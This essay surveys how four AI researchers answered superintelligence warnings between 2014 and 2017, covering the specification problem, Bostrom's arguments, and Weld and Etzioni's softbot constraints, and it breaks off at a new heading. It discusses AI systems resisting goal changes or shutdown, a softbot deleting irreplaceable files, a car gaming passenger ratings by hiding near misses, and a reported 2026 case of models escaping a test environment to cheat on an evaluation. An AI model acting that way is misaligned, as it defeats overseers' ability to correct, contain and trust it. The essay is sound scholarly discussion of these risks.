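# AI risk as a software-specification problem: what Dietterich, Horvitz, Etzioni and Brooks argued, 2014 to 2017

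## The dispute over superintelligence in 2014 and the words it used

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that people build machines more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and suffer a disaster from which humanity never recovers. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Before 2014, writers discussed the risk mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and a few popular books. That year it became a public controversy, and between 2014 and 2017 four prominent AI researchers, Thomas Dietterich, Eric Horvitz, Oren Etzioni and Rodney Brooks, replied to the people raising the alarm. All four wrote as engineers, treating AI as software or machinery whose failures have ordinary causes, but they disagreed about what those causes were and whether the alarm had any basis.

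### The alarm and the replies

The book behind most of the publicity was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) reports that Bostrom surveys how a superintelligent machine might arrive, argues that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic, and works through strategies for avoiding that. Many people heard of the book through admirers such as Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. On 3 August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Pasick (2014) reproduced the message in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, and users reposted it or marked it as a favourite thousands of times. In October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Musk called AI perhaps the biggest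 existential threat to mankind and asked for international regulation, according to Kedmey (2014) in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. He later gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, of which $1.5 million went towards a centre under Bostrom.

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking signed a column in The Independent, headed *Stephen Hawking* (2014), with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that the long-term effect of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the question. In December, when a reporter asked about the new software he used to speak, Hawking replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself too fast for biological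 evolution to keep up. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) also reported the milder view of Rollo Carpenter, who made the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge for a decently long time.

AI researchers responded partly out of irritation at who was issuing the warnings. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Brooks complained of high-profile people "in tech but not AI" and told everyone to relax. Dietterich and Horvitz were more polite. They opened *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) by observing that several luminaries had been speaking publicly about the threat, and in a longer article, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (October 2015), they noted that most of these people came from outside computer science. They also thought computer scientists had a duty to the public to lead in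 examining such worries, even if they judged the risk to be very small and far off.

The complaint about outsiders was only partly fair, since Russell had signed the May column and is a co-author of the leading textbook on AI. Brundage complained that many opinion pieces tried to debunk Musk and others by listing what the AI of the day could not do. Bostrom had argued that making a very capable machine safe might take decades, so the work should begin long before the machine exists. He had never claimed that the AI of the day was dangerous.

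### The argument in four steps

Stripped of demons, the case for worry runs as follows.

1. **A capable system pursues an objective.** An objective is the quantity or goal that designers build or train a system to maximise. Bostrom takes intelligence to measure how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are, and concludes that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Nothing in logic prevents a mind as able as Einstein's from wanting only to count blades of grass.
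2. **The objective omits things people value.** People care about a great many things and find it hard to write them all down. Brundage compares the result to a genie that grants the wish as spoken. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of a machine with orders to keep people safe and happy, which might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.
3. **Pursuing almost any objective favours gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.** Money, computing power and materials help with nearly every task, and a machine that somebody has switched off completes none. So a good planner has reason to seek the one and avoid the other without any instinct for survival. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and he adds that the planner also has reason to stop people from changing its goal. Russell had put this point together with the omission of human values in a short statement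 in 2014.
4. **A system more capable than its makers is hard to correct.** With ordinary software, an omission in the objective is a nuisance that somebody patches. Here the system can foresee the patch and has a reason to prevent it.

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, which is older than the book. In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. In his scenario, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine, without hating anyone, turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

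In Bostrom's 2003 paperclip example, the fault lies in the goal the programmers installed, though people often retell it as the story of a machine that takes an order too literally. Bostrom was not very worried about literal readings of requests. He suggested that designers need not spell out a goal in detail, since they could ask the superintelligence to work out what they meant. He did, however, recommend building the machine with an explicit goal structure and one clearly identified top goal, because a machine with a friendly top goal would then have reason to keep it. That recommendation gives some support to a later, common objection, the programmed-objective charge, which is that AI-risk arguments assume a machine that literally pursues one hand-written goal. Brooks's own answer to the paperclip example was that the machine it describes is impossible.

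Luke Muehlhauser, who defended the argument, then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit group that studies these risks. He wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that the harm would come as a side effect of a system using all available resources for its goal, not from a machine waking up and turning malicious. He added that the case does not depend on human-level AI arriving soon, and that he and Bostrom both expected it later than AI scientists did on average. He also conceded, though critics usually overlooked it, that the argument does not by itself establish a serious threat. The technical problems may look easier after a few more decades of research, or governments may deal with them as they dealt with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

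Hawking's remark about a machine redesigning itself comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off a runaway series of improvements, an "intelligence explosion". Brundage reports that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio both doubted the strong form of this idea. The four steps don't depend on an intelligence explosion, though it tends to get mixed in with them. A sudden jump in ability would make correction harder by leaving less time for it, but a machine that took thirty years to become more capable than its makers would pose the same difficulty.

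### Wiener's warning

Much of this reasoning was over half a century old. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a lecture in December 1959 that *Science* published the next year as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on war games because they could not train it on real wars. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but the country might not survive.

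Points in a war game are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Wiener advised anyone starting a machine too fast to interrupt to check first whether "the purpose put into the machine" is the one people actually want.

Wiener's reason for the advice differs from Bostrom's, and the difference matters for the engineers' replies. In Wiener's account, the machine is hard to correct because it acts on its data so fast that the action is over before people understand what is going on. An off switch does not help somebody who lacks the information to know when to press it. He compared the operator to a patient with sound muscles who falls because his nerves no longer report the position of his legs. This version of the fourth step requires neither superintelligence nor resistance from the machine. Wiener illustrated it with the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom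 to carry water and cannot make it stop. Dietterich and Horvitz named their "Sorcerer's Apprentice" risk, harm from a system that carries out a badly given instruction literally, after the same tale.

### Three kinds of fault

Engineers call the written account of what a program should do its specification, and a bug is an error that makes the program depart from it. Much of the dispute is about how broadly these two terms apply, which can be tested with an example as simple as a phone's route planner.

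Suppose a route planner's designers want to give people good journeys. They cannot measure how good a journey is, so they use travel time as a proxy and specify that the planner should return the route with the shortest travel time. If a programmer mixes up miles and kilometres for one region, the planner has a bug and returns slow routes there. A tester can find the bug by comparing the planner's answers with the specification, and correcting a line of code fixes it.

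Now suppose the code is perfect. The planner always returns the fastest route, which takes heavy traffic down a narrow street past a school. The tester finds no error because the program does exactly what the specification requires, but the specification is wrong. Computer scientists call this the specification problem, the difficulty of stating an objective so that a system pursuing it does what its designers want. Checking code against the specification cannot solve it, so someone has to notice that the route passes a school. The bottle factory and the paperclip machine are both examples of this problem.

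A third fault appears when designers train a program instead of writing its rules. In this version of the example, travel time is all that anyone cares about, so the specification is right. The designers train the planner on records of a million past trips, using a learning program that has no bugs. The ring road was nearly always quickest in those records, so the trained planner favours it, and still recommends it on the morning when a crash has closed it. Nobody wrote a preference for the ring road into the code or the specification, so there is no faulty line to correct. The designers can only change the data or the training method, train again, and test the result.

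Wiener had also anticipated this, describing checkers programs that adjusted the weight they gave to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, based on which weights had accompanied past wins. After ten to twenty hours of play, such a program could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen. He concluded more generally that designers who program machines this way lose an effective understanding of how the machines reach their conclusions.

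By contrast, Dietterich and Horvitz touched on the matter briefly in 2015. They wrote that guaranteeing the proper behaviour of systems built by machine learning was a technical challenge, and they classed it under programming errors. That classification is debatable, because engineers can check a bug against a specification but often have none that covers the case when the behaviour is learned.

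### The four researchers and where each stood

Thomas Dietterich was a professor at Oregon State University and, in 2015, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Eric Horvitz, a former president of the same scientific society, directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Washington. Of the four, these two conceded the most to the other side. They accepted that people will give machines objectives with important things missing, and they wanted researchers to work on the problem.

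Oren Etzioni had taught computer science at the University of Washington since 1991 and was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. He attacked the first step of the argument. In extracts the University of Washington published as *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he held that the frightening picture of AI confuses intelligence with autonomy. This is the plainest form of the tool argument, which holds that AI systems cannot turn against people because they have no aims of their own.

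The roboticist Rodney Brooks had run MIT's AI laboratory for a decade, according to MIT CSAIL's *Former CSAIL director's fear* (2014), and had co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. By 2014 he was chairman and chief technology officer of Rethink Robotics, which made a factory robot named Baxter. He too called AI a tool, but he relied more on the argument that a machine with intentions and a deep understanding of people was most likely centuries away.

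### What could settle it

The four men's own texts come first, because later writers have often confused their positions and only the texts are reliable evidence of who claimed what. Surveys of AI researchers help a little with the question of who was right, which the texts cannot settle, since Etzioni in particular appealed to what experts believe. Muehlhauser cautioned that AI scientists are experts at building systems but have a mixed record at forecasting them. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected more sharply that counting opinions does not address Bostrom's explanation of the danger, which gave his book its impact.

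Documents from after 2017 help trace influence, above all how replies to Musk and Hawking turned into a general objection to AI-risk arguments. Formal models help check the logic. A mathematician can prove that an agent with an incomplete objective will, under stated assumptions, do harm or resist correction, but the proof does not show whether any real machine meets those assumptions. The behaviour of trained systems up to 2026 is the most direct evidence on whether mis-stated objectives cause trouble in practice and which of the three faults is to blame. Dietterich, Horvitz, Etzioni and Brooks could have seen almost none of it when they wrote. It is weaker evidence on the fourth step, because researchers can still switch off most of the systems they are able to study.

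## Dietterich and Horvitz's list of five risks

Dietterich and Horvitz replied to the alarm about AI twice in 2015. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 26 January as a guest post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, a body that promotes computing research, while the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) was meeting in Austin, Texas. *Rise of Concerns about AI* followed in October as a signed opinion piece, or "Viewpoint", in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals. The two pieces share much of their wording, but several of the differences are in the passages that people argued about.

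### What changed between January and October

In January, Dietterich and Horvitz listed three important risks: programming errors, cyberattacks and the Sorcerer's Apprentice. They also mentioned airline accidents in which pilots had taken over from an autopilot, but did not list such handovers as a separate risk. By October they had added them to the list as "shared autonomy", along with the effects of automation on wages and wealth. Long extracts from the January text appear in *(misleading title removed)*, a 2015 post on the discussion site LessWrong whose title reflects a dispute over what they meant.

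Between January and October, Dietterich and Horvitz lowered the car's speed in the airport example from 300 mph to 125 mph and had it endanger pedestrians rather than run over them. They also softened their claims about superintelligence. In January they moved directly from the car to fears of out-of-control superintelligences, and attributed all of these cases to people instructing an algorithm badly. In October they wrote that "many" of the dystopian scenarios were variations on the airport story, which leaves room for others. They also dropped a sentence that had described AI doomsday scenarios as science fiction.

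The October text was less cautious than the January text in one respect. The January text ruled out putting AI algorithms in control of potentially dangerous systems until engineers can give a high degree of assurance that the algorithms will behave safely. In October Dietterich and Horvitz kept the general aim of safe behaviour, but their only condition for handing over high-stakes decisions was confidence that the systems could survive large-scale cyberattacks.

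### Bugs and cyberattacks

Dietterich and Horvitz started with programming errors, which are familiar from ordinary software and have sometimes been deadly. They wanted AI to be tested and validated as carefully as the software in autopilots and spacecraft. They also worried about how learned systems would behave and about the surprising situations that cars and home robots will meet. As a remedy, they suggested a supervising process that watches the system as it runs, checks whether its behaviour fits the designer's core intentions, and intervenes or raises an alarm when it does not.

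A supervisor of this kind needs the designer's core intentions in a form that a program can compare with behaviour, which is the specification problem again. If the route planner's supervisor checks only travel time, it will approve the street past the school. Dietterich seems to have been aware that any written list leaves a lot out. In the video that Communications of the ACM released with the article, he said the big challenge was robustness to "unknown unknowns", and gave the example of a system that recommends treatment for a patient with a new disease.

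Dietterich and Horvitz argued that AI gives criminals new targets for cyberattacks. Someone could tamper with the data that a system learns from, or with its utility model, which encodes its preferences and trade-offs. In the second case the attacker deliberately gives the system a wrong objective, so security and specification overlap, although Dietterich and Horvitz treated them as separate risks. For defence, they suggested using AI both to learn the fingerprints of malicious software and to detect abnormal behaviour inside a system.

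In 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz treated AI mainly as the target of cyberattacks. The emphasis had changed by November 2026, when Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100) published its latest five-yearly report. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the study's panel described cybersecurity as a major area for the abuse of AI and one where powerful systems might themselves do real-world harm.

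### The car and the airport

To explain the Sorcerer's Apprentice risk, Dietterich and Horvitz imagined a passenger telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. They asked whether the car would drive at 125 mph and endanger everyone else on the road. A car that did so would be following its instruction without a software bug, because the passenger mentioned only speed and left out everything else that matters on a journey.

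Dietterich and Horvitz went on to say that many scenarios about superintelligence are variations on the same theme, and that in all these examples people have "failed to correctly instruct the AI system". They added that the problem was not new. Their account concedes a good deal to Bostrom, but it also makes the problem sound manageable, because engineers can build machines that cope with bad instructions.

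But "instruct" covers two different mistakes. In the airport story, a passenger leaves something out of a request to a finished car, while in the paperclip story, programmers leave something out of the goal they build into the system. The stories are comparable in that both involve an omission, but the remedies in the Viewpoint suit the passenger's mistake much better than the programmers'.

Dietterich and Horvitz proposed three requirements. An AI system must reason about what people intend and not carry out commands literally, so a self-driving car should know that a passenger in a hurry still wants to arrive alive. It must also judge whether most people would call the requested behaviour "normal" or "reasonable", because some passengers really do want to go 125 mph, and a car that only inferred their intentions would do it. And it must work with people to get guidance, which includes knowing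 when to stop and "ask for directions". Formal models can calculate the value of asking, which depends on how unsure the car is about what the passenger wants.

These remedies assume that the car's designers have already given it the objective of doing what passengers mean, and they had to express that objective somehow. If they trained the car on the ratings passengers give after each trip, the ratings would be a proxy, and a car that learned to collect good ones might flatter its passengers or hide a near miss from them. The remedies therefore move the specification problem from passengers to designers. Designers may well find it easier to solve, since they have time and test tracks that a passenger late for a flight lacks, but Dietterich and Horvitz did not make that argument.

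Their first remedy is close to what Bostrom had suggested in 2003. They disagree with him mainly over correction. Dietterich and Horvitz required that AI systems always be open to feedback, as an engineer requires a car to have brakes. Bostrom argued that a capable planner has a reason not to stay open to feedback, because it might change the planner's goal. Dietterich and Horvitz did not rebut this or say how designers could keep a system open. *(misleading title removed)* made a similar complaint about the January text, that it does not engage with the idea that superintelligence makes control a harder kind of problem.

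The same critic's second objection has held up less well. He said that a machine would need common sense to tell what counts as reasonable, and that this was hopelessly beyond the technology of the day. That was a fair description in 2015. The AI100 panel of 2021 still expected AI to struggle with common-sense reasoning, but large language models such as ChatGPT have since overturned that forecast, according to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news report. Systems can now say fairly well what most people would think of driving at 125 mph to catch a flight. But the Viewpoint's remedies require a system to act on this knowledge as well as have it, and whether it does is a separate question.

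### Shared control and wages

Dietterich and Horvitz used "shared autonomy" to mean arrangements in which people and machines pass control back and forth. They favored such arrangements. Players of the online game Foldit, working with computers, had solved in three weeks a structural problem in virus research that neither could have solved alone. Shared autonomy becomes dangerous when control has to change hands quickly. A pilot who has not been watching closely takes over from the autopilot without a detailed picture of the situation, and may decide badly. They cited China Airlines Flight 006 as an example. Wiener's operator likewise had a working switch but did not know when to use it.

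Dietterich and Horvitz proposed software that anticipates when it will need a person and supplies the information that the person will lack. Horvitz had long worked on this problem, and the article cites his 1999 paper on "mixed-initiative" interfaces, in which user and program take turns to lead. The approach works for handovers that a system can predict, such as at the end of a motorway. It does little when the system fails without detecting the failure, and the LessWrong critic observed that AI systems were notoriously bad at detecting when they had gone wrong.

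On the economy, Dietterich and Horvitz argued that AI-based automation was at least partly responsible for the growing gap between output per head and the median wage. They offered no engineering remedy, writing that the questions go beyond computer science to policies that would share the benefits broadly.

The evidence on AI's effect on jobs was still mixed in November 2026. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a news account of the new AI100 report, cites a Stanford measurement of employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations where AI already does part of the work, such as programming and customer service. By June 2026, their employment was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed jobs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found slower hiring of young people in such occupations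 but no rise in unemployment, and a Danish study found no effect on pay or hours.

### Loss of control and the intelligence explosion

Dietterich and Horvitz explicitly put near-term engineering risks ahead of superintelligence. But they also wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating the loss of control of machine intelligence "via any pathway", even if they judge the risks to be very small and far in the future. They wanted deeper study of superintelligence and of other routes to "even temporary losses of control", followed by safety practices if the study found significant risk.

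In one of those other routes, Dietterich and Horvitz thought, an autonomous system with access to dangerous resources could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent if it lacked careful oversight and failsafe mechanisms. Their examples of such resources were devices that can synthesise billions of biologically active molecules, large parts of the financial markets, major weapons, and online markets where a program can hire people and machines to do tasks. This concern is closer to Wiener's than to Bostrom's.

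Dietterich and Horvitz were more sceptical of the intelligence explosion. They noted that nobody had explored it deeply in formal work, and said it conflicted with what computer scientists understand about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning.

Dietterich (2015) explained the reasoning in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for the website Edge. Virtually all interesting problems of inference, such as finding the best strategy in a game or the structure of a molecule, are NP-hard, so, as far as anyone knows, the number of steps needed to solve them grows exponentially with their size. If a problem with *n* parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. So a machine that merely built faster machines would gain very little from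 each generation.

To get a runaway, in Dietterich's account, a system has to repeat four steps:

1. It runs experiments on the world, since pure reasoning seldom extends knowledge beyond what people already have.
2. It discovers new simplifying structures, regularities that let an algorithm avoid the exponential cost.
3. It designs and builds new computing devices and algorithms that exploit those structures.
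4. It grants the new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can do the same again.

Dietterich thought that experiments and automated design were clearly feasible. He would not count on the simplifying structures running out, because few computer scientists would say that their research had reached its limits. He knew of no system that had taken the fourth step, and he considered it the only dangerous one, because nobody could rule out an explosion with enough repetition. He therefore proposed limiting the resources that an automated designer can give its products at that step. Some had warned that a devious system could persuade people to give it more. Dietterich replied that such stories make great science fiction, but that in practice the limit is easy to enforce, and engineers do so every day when they test new devices.

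The complexity argument is a decent reason to doubt a sudden intelligence explosion. It gives much less reason to doubt superintelligence, because the same limits apply to human brains, and a machine does not have to solve NP-hard problems exactly to be better than people at planning or persuasion. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that self-design might still bring significant jumps in ability.

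Dietterich's confidence about test limits looks less justified after July 2026. That month, Infobae reports, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their isolated test environment without being ordered to and had entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models. The models were trying to cheat on an evaluation of hacking ability. OpenAI was running the evaluation without the usual safeguards, and the models were not devices designed by another AI. Still, engineers were testing a new system, the situation in which Dietterich had expected limits to be easy.

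### The quarrel over "science fiction"

In January 2015 most of the press reported only Horvitz's reassurance about AI. He had just received the AAAI's Feigenbaum Prize, and in a video about it he mentioned the concern that people might lose control of certain kinds of intelligences, then said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." On 28 January Prowse (2015), a Twitter user, shared a BBC story headlined "AI will not kill us, says Microsoft Research chief". ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* contrasted the video with the views of Hawking and Musk, and HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* contrasted it with those of Bill Gates. In March Fortune (2015) included the same remark in a collection of views from experts who thought robots were no threat to humanity.

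The headline writers left out Horvitz's next sentence, in which he said that people would be very proactive in how they field AI systems. He was optimistic because he expected people to take precautions, not because he thought none were needed. In the same article, ITPro also reported that he expected machine intelligence to reach a human-level consciousness.

The January text partly supported the reassuring reading. The LessWrong author quoted it only up to the sentence that placed doomsday scenarios "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". A commenter called jsteinhardt, who knew Dietterich's and Horvitz's work, objected that the quotation broke off in the middle of a paragraph. *misleading title removed*, a copy of the same thread, shows that the next sentence began with "However" and said that a great deal of work remained. The text then called for funding and set out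 the rule against putting untested algorithms in charge of dangerous systems. The LessWrong author added the missing paragraphs and took down his title, but he insisted that Dietterich and Horvitz had written the sentence and meant it.

He was right that the phrase was there. The computer scientist Michael Littman also used it that week, calling enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction", as Polhemus (2015) recorded in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*. Littman too appealed to computational complexity. Dietterich used the phrase more narrowly elsewhere. According to his employer, Oregon State University, he considered it more science fiction than fact that machines would become self-aware and try to exterminate humans. Bostrom's paperclip machine needs no self-awareness, so Dietterich could hold this view and still accept most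 of the four steps. The sentence in the January text covered every "AI doomsday scenario", which was more than the rest of the text could support.

When the Viewpoint appeared in October, Microsoft's own announcement, Linn's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, quoted the sentence about loss of control before any of the near-term risks.

### The panel, the open letter and the hundred-year study

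Horvitz was organising work on these questions well before Musk's tweet. In 2008 and 2009 he and Bart Selman of Cornell University co-chaired an AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, which ended with a meeting at Asilomar, California. That meeting inspired AI100, a project Horvitz co-founded and Stanford plans to continue for a century. In the Viewpoint, he and Dietterich named the panel and AI100 as models for studying loss of control.

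Both men also signed the open letter on AI that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks, published in January 2015. Russell's name came first, followed by Dietterich's and Horvitz's. The signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and declared that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", as quoted in Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*. Musk and Hawking also signed, as The Spinoff notes, so people who had raised the alarm and these two critics of it agreed on the need for research. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that reporters had turned a document with nothing ominous in it into a doomsday warning.

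By July 2017 Horvitz counted superintelligence among the open questions, but he listed biased classifiers in medicine and criminal justice, new forms of surveillance, manipulation and lost jobs as imminent concerns. For the longer term, he wanted conversations to bridge the differences of opinion about superintelligence and malevolent AI. He also wanted researchers to spell out how things might go wrong, with help from engineers who knew software verification, security and failsafe design. This was the Viewpoint's programme without its verdict of "very small and far in the future".

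AI100 published its first report in 2016 and its second in 2021. The third, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. An international panel led by Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, answered twelve standing questions and compared its answers with those of the 2021 panel. Smith lists among the new report's main conclusions that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging, and that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. This is the panel's judgement, which Horvitz and Dietterich may or may not share. According to SVVN, Wooldridge told reporters that nobody had foreseen the success of large language models or how fast they would spread.

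## Etzioni's argument that intelligence is not autonomy

Oren Etzioni answered Musk and Hawking in December 2014, a few weeks before Dietterich and Horvitz published their first piece. He conceded much less than they did because he thought the fear of AI rested entirely on confusing intelligence with autonomy. His essay appeared on the website Backchannel, and his University of Washington page lists it as *AI Won't Exterminate Us — it Will Empower Us*.

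### The calculator

Etzioni argued that a machine can be intelligent without being autonomous, and that the popular picture of AI wrongly "equates intelligence with autonomy". *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), a post on the blog The Dragon's Tales, reproduces much of his reasoning. In the picture he rejected, a smart computer will create its own goals, have its own will, and use its speed and databases to beat humans. Etzioni compared AI programs to calculators, which never start making their own calculations. AI programs do bigger jobs, such as analysing large data sets or keeping up with medical research, but they too need people to give them input and directions. He said that IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy, had "zero autonomy" and no desire to play Wheel of Fortune.

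He also argued from timing, writing that full artificial intelligence within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid striking the earth and annihilating everyone. By October 2016 he had softened this view. He told *Scientific American*, in the article *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, that the existential risks were decades if not centuries away, and that over a thousand years it was "absolutely" possible for AI to spell doom. He still argued that AI was a tool. In a TEDxSeattle talk that November, covered by GeekWire (2016), he called AlphaGo "nothing more than a fancy calculator". The Google DeepMind program had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, but it could not explain the game and did not know it had won. Etzioni said his six-year-old son was more autonomous than any AI system because the boy could make his own choices and cross the street.

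Etzioni (2017) gave the fullest version of this argument in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture at Stevens Institute of Technology in October 2017. He called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal notions" and drew a two-by-two table. He put teenagers drinking on a Saturday night in the box for high autonomy and low intelligence, and AlphaGo in the opposite box, since it could choose a move but could not decide to play a different game. He ended by comparing AI to a fancy pencil that people can use to draw nice pictures or horrific ones.

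Bostrom also uses the word "orthogonal", but his orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent system can have, while Etzioni claims that intelligence does not give a system goals of its own. Both claims could be true and Bostrom's argument would still hold, because in his paperclip story the programmers supply the goal.

### Two senses of "autonomy"

Etzioni used "autonomy" in two senses. Sometimes he meant choosing one's own ends, as a rebellious robot in a film does and a calculator cannot. At other times he meant acting without supervision. A computer virus is autonomous only in the second sense, because its author decides its purpose and it then copies itself from machine to machine without further instructions. Etzioni called viruses scary in 2014, and in the Stevens lecture he said their danger comes from their autonomy. So on his own account, a program can do massive damage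 without having aims of its own. The same is true of the weapons that worried him, which launch themselves and kill somebody without a person making the decision, but still carry out somebody's purpose.

The tool argument is a good answer to the fear that a machine will form hostile aims, which many headlines and most films about AI depicted, but it does not answer the specification argument, in which people give the machine its aim and leave something out of it.

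Commenters on LessWrong made this objection in a thread about the essay, *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*. One wrote that an autonomous AI does not need to create its own final goals to do harm, because the will that people give it is enough. Another argued that a short loop of code could turn a general problem solver into an agent by repeatedly giving it the state of the world and acting on its answers. A third partly defended Etzioni, arguing that he was right not to equate general intelligence with autonomy because nobody in the thread had rigorously shown that they are inseparable. That seems fair, but the specification argument only requires that people combine them. There is money in doing so, because an assistant that needs approval for every step saves its owner little work.

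### The softbot that deleted the files

Etzioni had co-written a technical paper on this problem twenty years earlier. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to stop machines from harming people while obeying their orders. The title refers to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. In one example, somebody tells a "softbot", or software robot, to reduce disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that it has not backed up. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

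Daniel Weld and Etzioni treated this as a planning problem. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. They considered giving it a utility function, which would score every state of the world and lower the score for damage. The planner would then have to look for the best plan instead of an acceptable one, and in the worst case would have to examine every possible plan. So they chose two kinds of constraint that take less computation to check.

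The stricter kind is called dont-disturb. Let C be a condition, such as "this file exists or has a copy on tape", let W₀ describe the world when the agent receives its order, and let Wⱼ describe it after the plan's *j*th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that is true in W₀ is also true in every Wⱼ. The constraint therefore prohibits only new damage. If a file that should be private is already readable by everyone when the agent starts, the agent does not have to fix it.

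The milder kind, restore, applies only after the last action. Any instance of C that was true in W₀ must then be true again, unless the goal requires it to be false. A softbot under restore may decompress old mail files to search them, but must compress them again afterwards.

Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb constraints above the user's orders and restore constraints below them. The softbot should therefore refuse an order to free up disk space if it can do so only by destroying protected files, but it will leave a file uncompressed if there is no other way to carry out an order.

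In the disk example, the planner considers deleting a document called paper.tex. Before it adds any action to its plan, it compares the action's effects with every constraint, and here it finds a conflict, because the document has no copy on tape. It then has four possible repairs:

1. **Disavow.** The planner can ignore the conflict if the effect was already true at the start. But paper.tex exists, so this fails.
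2. **Confront.** If the action does damage only under certain conditions, the planner can make sure those conditions don't hold. Deletion has no such conditions, so this fails too.
3. **Evade.** The planner can add a step that makes the result acceptable. Copying paper.tex to tape would do.
4. **Refuse.** The planner can drop the action and look for another way to free space.

So the softbot either archives the document and then deletes it, or leaves it alone. The check is fast, since its running time grows only with the number of effects the action has times the length of the constraint.

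Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that they had assumed a planner with complete and correct information, in a world that nothing else changes, where every action has exactly the expected effects. They doubted whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm, and they had no good way to limit the resources an agent uses up. "To make an omelet, you have to break some eggs," they wrote, and the hard question was how many. Writing the constraints is also difficult. The rule about tape, for example, would let the softbot delete an archived file that another program needs that same afternoon. A list of prohibitions is easier to write than a full account of what people value, but either can leave things out.

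### Murphy's Law of AI

Etzioni returned to the disk example in the 2017 Stevens lecture. He imagined telling a voice assistant to reduce the use of his hard drive, then learning that it had deleted a data set that took years to assemble, along with a funding proposal and all its copies. In *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, an opinion piece for Communications of the ACM, Etzioni (2018) changed the deleted file to a PhD thesis. He also stated a "Murphy's Law of AI", which holds that an AI given a goal will achieve it whether or not you like the implications. He referred readers to the Sorcerer's Apprentice and to his paper with Weld.

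Etzioni did discuss machines that pursue goals literally, in nearly the same terms as Dietterich and Horvitz. But he blamed the problem on machines' complete lack of common sense at the time. He used the problem to show that Asimov's laws are impractical and that "harm" is hard for a regulator to define. He did not connect it to superintelligence.

Etzioni may have kept the two apart because a machine too stupid to spare a thesis seems too stupid to threaten anybody, and a smarter one would know better. But a planner that knows its owner will be furious still has no reason to spare the thesis if its objective mentions only disk space.

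In June 2018, Etzioni told Pasovsky (2018), in *Why Stereo Systems Won't Turn into the Death Star*, that he badly wanted software that would show a little initiative. In that article, "Murphy's law of AI" meant only that programs go wrong in every way they can.

### Rules for owners

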